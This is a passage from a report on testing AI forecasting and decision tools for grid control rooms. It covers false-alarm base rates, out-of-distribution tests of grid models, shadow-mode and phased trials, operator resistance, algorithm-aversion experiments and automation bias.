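The comparison also has to cover every forecasting horizon and input that operators depend on. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) finds that some large forecasting models, pretrained on many kinds of data, are accurate over short horizons but often make poor use of weather inputs. Such a model could perform best on two-hour forecasts in mild weather and then miss a sudden fall in wind generation.

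### Base rates and false alarms

Fault detectors need a different calculation because faults are rare. Suppose a utility monitors 100 transformers for 100 days, which makes 10,000 equipment-days, and faults occur on 5 of them. Its detector catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of healthy equipment-days.

True alarms: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

False alarms: 9,995 × 0.02 = 199.9

Share of alarms that are real: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 199.9) = 2.3%

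Operators therefore get about 5 true alarms and 200 false ones, or two false alarms a day and a true one about every three weeks. The detector is right on 98% of equipment-days, but one that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.95%.

Catching every fault would only raise the share of real alarms to 2.4%. The false-alarm rate has to fall instead:

| Healthy days wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
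|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 9% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 19% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 49% |

How far the false-alarm rate must fall depends on how much work and disruption each alarm causes. If an operator can check an alarm at the desk in five minutes, it may be acceptable for only one in five to be real, which requires cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its original level. If each alarm means taking a transformer out of service, the utility may want at least half to be real, which requires cutting the rate to roughly a fortieth. Operators who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop responding to them.

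Engineers can raise the detector's threshold, but it will then miss more faults. They can also require alarms on two consecutive days. If false alarms were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.04%. Many aren't, because a broken sensor usually gives bad readings the next day too. Waiting the extra day also delays true alarms. Or engineers can monitor only the riskiest equipment. If a tenth of the equipment-days contained four of the five faults, about 16% of alarms would be real, but the utility would miss the fifth fault.

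Five faults are also too few to prove that a detector catches 95% of faults. A detector that catches only 55% would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Engineers need to add older faults from the records, similar faults from other utilities and simulated ones before they trust the 95% figure.

### Simulating conditions the model has never met

Engineers can use a simulator to add a line, remove several at once or raise the load until the voltage collapses. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three publicly released models this way. Each is a large neural network trained to estimate power flows or generator settings, and most were trained on many different grids. The researchers compared them with the DC approximation, a standard simplified calculation that ignores voltage differences and losses.

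After extra training on a 118-bus network (a bus is a point where lines meet), a model called GENCO was 7.6 times as accurate as the simple DC approximation. The researchers then lengthened 12 of the lines. At five times the original length, GENCO was no longer more accurate than the DC approximation, and at ten times its errors were more than twice as large. Another model, LUMINA, doesn't take line characteristics as an input, so its answers stayed the same while the correct ones changed.

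Heavier load produced a similar pattern. On a 2,000-bus network, LUMINA's errors were 2.5 times smaller than the simple method's at normal load but 16 times larger at the network's limit. The third model, GridSFM, did much better and kept its lead up to the limit, but it still produced answers beyond the limit, where no valid solution exists.

The models were unpredictable on networks absent from their training. LUMINA was 17 times worse than the simple method on a new network, even though the network's size and four other properties were within the range of the training data.

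None of the models gave any warning that its answers had become unreliable. Testers could also miss the problem if they relied on a single score. When Jolotia and Pareek added one short, heavily loaded line, GridSFM's error in generation cost stayed at 1.1%, but the nearest generators' breaches of their reactive-power limits grew from 23% to 482% of their permitted range.

Utilities do build new lines and reach record loads, although few will make a line ten times longer, and these tests used benchmark networks rather than real ones. More varied training helps only partly. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained models on several small networks and tested them on an unfamiliar 500-bus one. Randomly varying the line data in training improved the results by up to 54.6%. But training on several small networks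 did no better than training on the best single one, and worse than training on the 500-bus network itself. A utility that buys a ready-made model should therefore expect to train it on its own network, and to repeat the simulations before energising a new line.

Language-model assistants need similar testing, but their results also depend on their instructions, the wording of the question and the software they can use. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed that can vary these factors one at a time. It can also make a scenario harder until the model fails, which gives a utility a better idea of the model's safety margin than a pass mark on a fixed set of questions.

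### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data while the utility records its outputs but doesn't use them for operation. Earlier tests usually use data that engineers have cleaned, but live readings can arrive late, stop without warning or come from a meter that a crew has just disconnected. Shadow mode shows whether the tool handles such readings and whether its outputs arrive in time to be useful.

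The length of a trial should depend more on the conditions it covers than on the number of months. A trial of a load forecasting tool should include at least one summer peak and one winter peak, and a mild winter doesn't count. If the vendor updates the model during the trial, the utility should start again, or at least repeat the tests that the update could affect.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, began using an upgrade to its main load-forecasting software on 6 December 2022, about two weeks before Winter Storm Elliott. In the days before the storm, staff discovered that the new forecasts counted the effect of holidays twice. According to the vendor, Itron, ERCOT had not had time to test the changes thoroughly and relied on other forecasts. Demand on 22 December exceeded the day-ahead forecast by nearly 5,900 MW. An ERCOT forecaster later said that the backup forecasts had larger errors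 than the Itron models would have had. The new software may have been the better choice, but ERCOT had no good way to know that without a proper trial.

Operators shouldn't see the tool's outputs at first. If they do, some will quietly use them, and the existing method's results will then partly reflect the new tool. Tools that recommend actions are harder to test this way because nobody carries out the recommendations, so their effects remain unknown. Engineers can use contingency analysis to compare the tool's proposal with the operator's actual decision, but that only tests the next step, not what would have happened over the following hour.

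### Testing operators and the tool together

How well operators do with a tool depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose that in 100 simulated decisions the tool alone makes 5 mistakes and operators alone make 10. If operators using the tool catch 4 of its 5 mistakes and reject 1 good recommendation, they make 2 mistakes. If they catch only 1 of its mistakes and reject 8 good recommendations, they make 12, which is more than they make without the tool.

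Before limited use begins, the utility can use its training simulator to measure how the tool affects operators' decisions. Operators should work through comparable scenarios with and without the tool, on both day and night shifts. Some scenarios should include wrong outputs at unpredictable moments. Useful measures include the time to a correct decision, the share of wrong outputs caught, the share of good outputs rejected, and whether operators missed anything else while dealing with the tool. Experiments in other fields give good reason to expect that some operators will follow wrong advice.

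Published trials rarely measure whether a tool improves operators' decisions. *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* (2026) describes forecasts that engineers at SP Energy Networks, a British network company, tried in a web application. The researchers had already scored the forecasts on the windiest 20% of days and found three districts where the stated probabilities were unreliable. The engineers said the tool improved their awareness and readiness before severe weather, but the researchers didn't measure whether it improved their decisions. Abubakkar and colleagues say that only a control-room pilot could show whether their model's explanations help operators in extreme weather. In July 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) announced a project with Amazon Web Services to evaluate AI tools for grid operators. One of its aims is to reduce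 the burden on operators.

### Limited use and full use

In limited use, operators rely on the tool for real decisions, but only in one area, on certain shifts or in ordinary weather. The existing method keeps running alongside it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to set thresholds at which they will return to non-AI systems. For a load forecast, the threshold might be three daily peak errors above 4% in a month, or one above 6%. The shift supervisor should be able to withdraw the tool without asking the project team.

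A trial in calm weather reveals little about how the tool will perform in storms. The utility can extend the tool to all routine days but keep using the existing method in severe weather until the tool performs better in those conditions in shadow mode. Even when the tool is in full use, some conditions will remain untested, and its accuracy can fall.

### Why PJM stopped some of its trials

PJM's experience shows that an AI project can fail even when its model passes its accuracy tests. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) draw four lessons from PJM's trials in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*: volunteers can make only limited progress with machine learning, a project should begin with its end use in mind, human judgment remains necessary, and small productivity tools are a sensible start.

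A volunteer team built a model to forecast net interchange, the power that PJM exchanges with its neighbours. It performed very well on some connections, and the team planned to put it into production. PJM ended the project because no dedicated staff could evaluate and maintain the model.

Two anomaly detectors had a different weakness. One detected unusual patterns of load. It could show a storm moving across the region but not what operators should do about it, so PJM dropped it. The other detected unusual bids in a financial market linked to grid congestion. It could show that a bid was different but not that anything was wrong with it, and analysts had no procedure for following up.

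PJM also tested models that read outage tickets to work out when new equipment would go live. The best model balanced false alarms and missed cases reasonably well, but each company wrote its tickets differently and the text needed too much preparation, so PJM left this critical task to people. Another project used machine learning to help choose which distribution feeders to disconnect in an emergency. It passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before issuing it. The least ambitious trial, a chatbot that searched PJM's public manuals and rules, was the most promising.

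These are PJM's own accounts, and they include few accuracy figures. Still, they suggest that before a utility tests a model, it should know who will maintain it and what an operator will do differently when it produces an output. If nobody can answer these questions, the project should stop, however accurate the model is.

### TAIGR and shared testing

Many utilities can't run all these tests alone. Stewart and colleagues point out that large utilities have their own testbeds and research partners, while small ones have less freedom to experiment.

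Idaho National Laboratory started Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) to fill part of this gap. In *TAIGR*, Huffman (2025) describes a two-day workshop at which many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. The laboratory and its industry partners then launched AMARANTH, a project funded by the Energy Department, to work on the safety and resilience of grid AI. TAIGR is modelled on an existing federal programme that tests industrial control equipment for security flaws. Participation is voluntary. Researchers can use the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which operates at up to 138 kilovolts, so they can let an AI tool make a serious mistake on real equipment without cutting power to any customers.

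In August 2025, TAIGR's working groups had not yet developed their test procedures. AVEVA's *AI Safety on the Electric Power Grid* advertises a talk about the software company's work with the laboratory to assess AI models, but gives no results. TAIGR is therefore a promising place to test a tool, but buyers cannot yet ask for a TAIGR certificate.

Small utilities can still run a cheap, useful test by withholding their most recent year of data, including its worst storm, and asking each vendor to forecast that year using only the information available at the time.

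## Why staff resist AI tools and how to introduce them

A tool can pass all its tests and still achieve nothing because operators ignore it. Staff resist for several reasons, and some of these are good grounds for changing the tool or stopping the project. Managers may miss them if they treat resistance as an attitude problem and respond with a training day and encouragement. A utility should find out which reasons apply before it tries to persuade anyone.

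### Six reasons for resistance

Past false alarms are the easiest reason to understand for staff resistance to AI tools. When faults are rare, even a detector that looks accurate can raise about forty false alarms for every true one, and operators who have spent months checking them will expect the next one to be false. They will be right while the false-alarm rate stays high, so engineers should change the detector before asking anyone to trust it. Operators then need to see its new record, because the alarms will look the same as before.

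Some operators object to outputs that nobody can explain. Sean Burri, an engineer at the American utility Dominion Energy, gives the example of a model that predicts power will be back in 45 minutes rather than 60. If engineers can't see why, they may ignore the prediction. The objection matters more for advice that operators must act on within minutes than for a forecast they can compare with the measured load. Before switching lines, an operator needs to know at least which overload the action relieves and which equipment the tool assumes is available, so a tool that can't show both isn't ready for this use.

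Only management can solve the problem of blame. An investigator can ask operators why they didn't check a bad recommendation before following it, or use the log to prove that a recommendation they overruled was right. Operators worried about their careers will then either avoid the tool or copy its recommendations, depending on which mistake the company punishes more severely.

A new tool can also add work. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the French transmission operator, describe how control rooms kept adding applications and screens until operators had dozens to watch. They also say that conventional optimisation tools ignore operators' experience and preferred way of thinking, which makes operators less willing to accept them. The utility can check whether a tool adds work by timing the whole task with and without it, including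 the checking and paperwork. If the task takes longer and the decisions are no better, operators are right to refuse the tool.

When staff fear for their jobs, the utility should tell them the facts about its plans. If the business case assumes fewer operators per shift, staff will eventually find out and then doubt everything else the project team has told them. Staffing is also a safety issue, because somebody has to run the network when the tool is unavailable. If the planned night shift would be too small to do that, the utility should change the plan.

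The last reason is loss of craft. Marot and colleagues say that operators know their own area of the grid deeply and can need months of training to learn a different system. They warn that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to depend on a tool and gradually lose this expertise, which could be catastrophic when the tool fails. An operator who complains that the software has taken over the interesting part of the job is describing the same process, even if the complaint may sound sentimental. The utility should leave operators some problems to solve themselves.

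Not all resistance is justified. Some operators will reject a tool after one bad forecast, even if the old method had a worse month.

### How Enbridge's controllers explained away a leak

Control room staff were discounting valid warnings long before they had AI. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and released about 840,000 gallons of crude oil, much of which reached the Kalamazoo River. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, control room staff in Edmonton took more than 17 hours to recognise the leak.

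The pipe broke near the end of a planned shutdown, when controllers expected the pressure to fall. Conventional leak-detection software, which compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, raised repeated alarms. Staff attributed them to column separation, a gap that forms when low pressure turns some of the oil to vapour. This explanation was plausible because column separation can cause false leak alarms. It also implied that the line needed more oil, and the controllers restarted the pumps twice. About 81% of the spilled oil entered the pipeline during those restarts.

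Enbridge's procedures gave controllers ten minutes to resolve such a condition before they had to shut the line down, but they ran the pumps for much longer. Despite the alarms, they did not realize there was a leak until an employee of a local gas company phoned to report oil on the ground.

The investigators listed inadequate training of control-room staff among the company's many failings. The controllers weren't hostile to their software, so this isn't staff resistance in the usual sense, but it shows how staff can attribute each new alarm to a familiar innocent cause, particularly when that cause is sometimes the real one. A useful rule for any alarm, from AI or not, is that whoever dismisses it must name a reading that would be different if the alarm were real, and check it. If that reading is still unavailable or ambiguous when the time limit runs out, the operator should treat the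 alarm as real.

### What surveys and unions say

The NERC white paper includes a survey of 47 people from the industry. About 12% feared for their jobs, 41% called AI tools incredibly risky and 3% would avoid them at all costs. If a tool failed, 28% would not know what to do.

These figures are only indicative. In a group of 47, 3% is one or two people. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the share of the whole industry that considers the tools incredibly risky could be from about 27% to 55%. People who call a tool risky may also still use it carefully, so calling it risky is not the same as resisting it. The 28% is the most useful result, because a utility can act on it by teaching operators the fallback before they start using the tool.

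There seems to be no larger survey of control-room staff from 2025 or 2026. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on answers from 110 experts, about half of them at system operators and utilities. It concludes that system operators need to change how they organise research and development to adopt AI faster while still testing it properly. However, the survey covered where machine learning could help, not whether staff would accept it.

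American unions have no common position on AI. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that some unions want stronger protections for workers, while the building trades are already benefiting from the construction of data centres. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the same division. Some union leaders who embrace AI also face opposition from their own members, according to *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026).

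Utility unions appear to have published little about control-room tools, and some have members with differing interests in AI. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, for example, represents both utility employees and electricians who build data centres. A utility therefore can't infer its operators' views from a national union's statements and should talk to the operators' local representatives before choosing a tool. The main issues are likely to be staffing levels and the use of the tool's logs in disciplinary cases.

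### Experiments on algorithm aversion

Much of the evidence on why people reject good advice from software comes from simple forecasting experiments. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five of them, with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how successful real applicants had been. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

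The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results, another made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next ten predictions or the model's.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a person's, and the model did better in 610 of those cases (82%). This group was still among the least likely to bet on the model. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce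 participants' confidence in themselves.

Participants also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be greater among people whose forecasts the model would replace. Many operators would be in that position, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because it comes from comparing separate experiments.

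The same researchers later found that simply letting people adjust a model's predictions reduced the aversion. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how school students had ranked in a maths test. They could use a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept all its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

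A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed. When participants couldn't change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use it. That rose to 71% when they could adjust the predictions by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can hardly correct an error of 17.5 percentiles, so participants apparently wanted some control but didn't need much. Those who could adjust the predictions also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

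*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Being able to adjust the predictions again made people more willing to use the model. The researchers also showed about half the participants graphs of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other factors. The graphs increased use only slightly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 180 participants had to choose whether to use the model, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a utility shouldn't expect explanations alone to overcome resistance, as they are mainly useful for helping operators check the output.

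### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments found that people prefer advice from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They then measured how far each participant moved towards it:

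Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice labelled as coming from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

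The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Participants in the weight experiment never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, too, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it, and aversion appeared after people had seen it err. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm with another adviser, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Operators who use a tool every day will see its errors and have their own judgment to defend, so aversion is the more likely problem once the tool has been in use for a while.

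### Do the results apply to trained operators?

None of these experiments took place in a control room. Most participants were students or people recruited online, who spent perhaps twenty minutes on an unfamiliar task and could lose a few dollars at most. Operators have years of experience, work in teams, and may have to explain a bad decision to an inquiry.

Expertise could make aversion worse. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the subject.

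But the 2015 and 2016 experiments gave the model and the participants the same information, so rejecting the model was nearly always a mistake. An operator may know something the tool doesn't, such as that a steelworks has closed for repairs or that a pressure gauge has been unreliable since Tuesday. Rejecting the tool for such a reason isn't aversion. Even in the bicycle experiment, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, which suggests they improved on its answers instead of ignoring them.

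These results can guide the design of a trial, but a utility can't use them to predict how many of its operators will reject a tool. Early errors will probably damage confidence more than they should, and operators will probably be more willing to use a tool they can adjust. For a load forecast, the utility could let the scheduler change the figure by up to 150 MW without comment and ask for a short reason for anything larger. It shouldn't impose a hard limit like the ones in the experiments. A limit improves results when the model is better than the person, but it would stop an operator from fully correcting a forecast that they can see is 300 MW too low. Operators can't adjust a switching plan by a few percent, but they can choose between several plans, as they do with GridOptions.

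### Introducing the tool

The utility should involve operators before it chooses a product. They can say which task wastes the most time and what information is missing from a vendor's demonstration. The group should include at least one sceptic and someone who regularly works nights, and the utility must pay for cover so they can leave the desk. Burri says Dominion's successful projects involved frontline employees, while others struggled because the company treated AI as something it could simply plug in. This is one engineer's opinion, and Burri gives no figures, but consulting operators costs little compared with buying a tool they won't use.

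The same operators should help write the test scenarios and agree on the reasons to stop. They will remember events such as an ice storm when half the meters failed, which a project team may not think to include. Before limited use begins, the utility should show all operators examples of the tool's mistakes alongside the existing method's mistakes on the same days. This will prepare them for the first error they see on shift, but it won't persuade everyone. In the 2015 experiments, such a comparison didn't prevent aversion, and *In Praise of Computation* found that some people shifted towards an algorithm when they learned something about it, but many did not.

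Once the tool is in use, operators need a quick way to record disagreement. One button and a list of four or five reasons are enough, such as "bad measurement", "crew on site", "breaks a limit", "too late" and "don't understand it". In an emergency, the operator should be able to reject the output immediately and add the reason afterwards. If the form takes three minutes, operators will mostly learn to accept the recommendation or close the window.

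The model's owner then has to answer the reports. Suppose three shifts report that an alarm sorter puts low pressure at a particular gas station too far down the list. Within a week or so, the owner should tell them what caused it and whether the ranking will change, and if not, why. The utility can post these answers where every shift will see them, including answers to reports that led to no change. Operators who never hear back will stop reporting, and the engineers will lose their best source of information about errors.

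Everyone should also know who is answerable for what. A utility could divide responsibility like this:

| Matter | Who is answerable |
|---|---|
| Approving the tool and its mode of operation | The head of control-room operations |
| Accuracy, updates and replies to reports | A named model owner |
| Accepting or rejecting an output | The operator on shift |
| Withdrawing the tool during a shift | The shift supervisor |
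| Having enough trained staff to work without it | The head of control-room operations |

Utilities should set a written limit on operators' responsibility. A fair rule is that operators who made the required checks face no discipline for accepting or rejecting an output in good faith, even if the result is bad. Reviewers should judge the decision on the information available at the time. Marot and colleagues list judging decisions by their outcomes among the biases that affect people in control rooms, and investigators can share it. Operators who skip a safety check, such as confirming that a crew is clear of a line, remain responsible for skipping it, whatever the tool recommended.

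Such a rule can't bind a court or a regulator, and the utility should tell its staff so. The utility can still promise not to blame an operator for a fault in the model. It also needs to protect a supervisor who withdraws a tool that later turns out to have been working properly. Without that protection, supervisors won't use their authority to withdraw tools.

### Measuring wrongful rejection

A questionnaire can show whether operators like a tool but not whether they use it well. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) makes the distinction that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, which can only be appropriate in relation to how well the system suits the task. For staff resistance, the behaviour to measure is the rejection of good outputs:

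Wrongful rejection rate = good outputs rejected ÷ all good outputs shown

Many utilities will find it easier to count how often operators accept the tool's recommendations, but this number can mislead them. Suppose two control rooms each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad:

| | Control room A | Control room B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 880 | 810 |
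| Bad recommendations accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Share of bad recommendations followed | 20% | 90% |

Operators in both rooms accept 90% of recommendations. Those in room B accept good and bad recommendations at the same rate, so their review adds nothing, while those in room A reject most of the bad recommendations and few of the good ones.

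Setting an acceptance target to reduce resistance makes matters worse, because it leads to over-reliance. If managers tell room A to accept 95% of recommendations, its operators must accept 50 of the 100 they now reject. Only 20 of those 100 are good, so the operators would have to follow at least 30 more bad ones.

The difficult part is deciding which outputs were good. Engineers can check a forecast against the actual load. If the model predicted 10,000 MW, the operator raised the forecast to 10,200 MW and the load reached 10,150 MW, the adjustment cut the error from 150 MW to 50 MW. Comparing the average errors with and without adjustments over a season shows whether operators' changes help, and in which conditions.

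Each month, an experienced operator and an engineer could review a random sample of the AI tool's recommended actions, both accepted and rejected, using contingency analysis and the information available at the time. They shouldn't know what the operator chose or what happened next. They should mark some cases as unclear rather than force a verdict, and keep a separate count of rejections that proved unnecessary but were reasonable at the time. For example, an operator who rejects a switching plan because nobody can confirm where a crew is has made the right decision, even if the crew turns out to have been away from the equipment.

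Reviewers also need to find outputs that operators ignored without pressing any button. The log can record whether anyone opened a warning, how long it was pending and whether the operator acted. Rare faults will produce too few real warnings to judge, so trainers should add realistic ones to simulator sessions. Small samples call for caution here too, because even if operators accept all 30 good recommendations in a test, the true wrongful rejection rate could be nearly 10%.

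The utility should use these results to improve the tool, the training or the procedure. If one reason accounts for most of the wrongful rejections, engineers can address it first. The utility should normally report the results for the whole control room rather than for each operator, because operators who suspect that the figures will appear in their appraisals will accept whatever the tool recommends while their decisions are being counted.

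## How operators come to rely on AI too much

Operators check a tool they distrust, and usually come to rely on it too much only after it has been right nearly always for months. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how over-reliance develops, mostly with pilots and students in simulators. They have found several mechanisms, and more than one can affect the same operator in a single shift.

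### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the tool didn't report it. For example, an alarm sorter might leave a slowly falling gas pressure off its short list, so the operator never opens the pressure trend. Control-room staff in Ohio were in a similar position before the 2003 blackout because they didn't know their alarm software had stopped. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, the operator might accept a switching step that assumes a breaker is closed when SCADA shows it open.

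In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in simulated flights where they could miss problems the automation failed to flag or follow its mistaken prompts. Making the pilots formally accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. A utility investigating an incident therefore can't rely on even an honest recollection of having checked, and should look at which screens the operator opened.

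In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the errors in an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

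| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid did better overall than students without it but missed far more of the events it didn't announce. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling operators how often a tool is wrong may therefore do little good if they still don't look for the errors.

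In a second experiment, with 144 students, adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either type of error. Control rooms often count on a colleague to catch mistakes, but a colleague who sees the same recommendation may trust it too.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful, or gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. When experts did realistic tasks, three studies found much weaker bias and four found none. This is encouraging for trained operators, but it may not fully apply on shift, when they usually have several things to do at once.

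### Complacency in monitoring

People monitor automation less closely when it seems to be working and they have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In their first experiment, 24 non-pilots did three flight tasks at once. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault.

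For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the variable automation caught 82% of the faults that the automation missed, compared with 33% for those with the constant automation. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults under both conditions.

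A water operator whose anomaly detector has worked steadily for a year may still check the tank levels on a quiet night. During a burst main, with crews and customers on the phone, the same operator is likely to rely on the detector to monitor the tanks. A test in which operators only watch the tool will therefore make them look more vigilant than they are.

Pilots can be slow to give up automation even when it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. It also reports an analysis of 143 aviation incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most common reason for that failure was distraction by another task, so a missed warning doesn't prove that the operator trusted the tool too much.

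### Habitual approval

Suppose a co-pilot tool prepares voltage commands and the operator confirms each one. In the first week, the operator compares every command with the voltages on the network display. After 300 good commands, the operator clicks "confirm" in two seconds, which isn't long enough to read the command.

Operators can come to rely on AI too much without ever deciding to stop checking it. Marot and colleagues explain this with a common psychological model in which people think of an action quickly, by intuition, and usually accept it when they reason more slowly. Expert operators rely on intuition to make good decisions quickly, but they can become overconfident and overlook an unusual detail. New operators are more likely to reason through each command, but they may take too long or miss other information.

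Over-reliance also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In a control room, accepting a switching plan may take one click, while rejecting it means working out another plan, running contingency analysis and perhaps telephoning a crew. An operator who doubts the plan may still accept it on a busy evening.

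### Attention to one trusted source

A tool that puts everything on one clear screen leaves the operator with fewer reasons to look anywhere else. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000) analyses a well-known example from aviation, the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, which killed 159 people. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their map, and entered "R" into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali.

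The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards the right course but continued to descend, apparently unaware of how close the mountains were. The computer's display showed the route clearly but not the terrain. A paper map could have corrected their understanding, but Endsley points out that people under time pressure tend to ignore a separate source, especially when it is harder to use.

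The same thing could happen with a wind forecast. The control-room screen shows expected wind output and the recommended reserves, but the measured output of each wind farm is two menus away. If the wind drops early, the operator may keep looking at the forecast even though the measurements already show the drop.

Checking a second screen helps only if its data comes from a different source. If a faulty meter feeds both the AI tool and the state estimator, the two may agree and both be wrong. An operator who wants to check a low line-flow reading should look at the meter at the other end of the line, or call the substation.

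### Loss of awareness of the network's state

Operators who plan how to relieve an overload learn which lines are near their limits and which plants can respond. They may learn much less from approving a plan made by an AI tool, and so be less prepared to work without the tool when it fails.

Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested how automation affects it. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, at five levels of control from fully manual to fully automated. The system then failed and they had to decide for themselves. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

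Participants with more automation could still perceive the relevant information, but they understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was most likely because they had gone from processing information actively to receiving it passively. Participants who kept more control over the decision lost less awareness. An operator could therefore read every value on the screen correctly and still not know why a line is close to its limit.

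Suppose an AI tool stops working just as a line becomes overloaded, and the operator has 15 minutes to relieve it. Switching takes four minutes. An operator who has followed the afternoon's power flows might need two minutes to understand the problem, which leaves nine to choose and check a response. One who has only approved the tool's recommendations might need eight minutes, which leaves three.

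Endsley's presentation also reports that, among ten levels of automation compared, people recovered most slowly from a failure when the automation had lined up tasks for them in advance. A co-pilot tool that prepares a long switching sequence does something similar. If the sequence stops after step six of twelve, the operator must work out what those steps did to the network before deciding whether to continue or go back.

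### Bainbridge's ironies and the decay of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating part of a job can make the operator's remaining tasks harder. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the others, which are often the rarest and most difficult. The operator also has to monitor the automation, although people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods.

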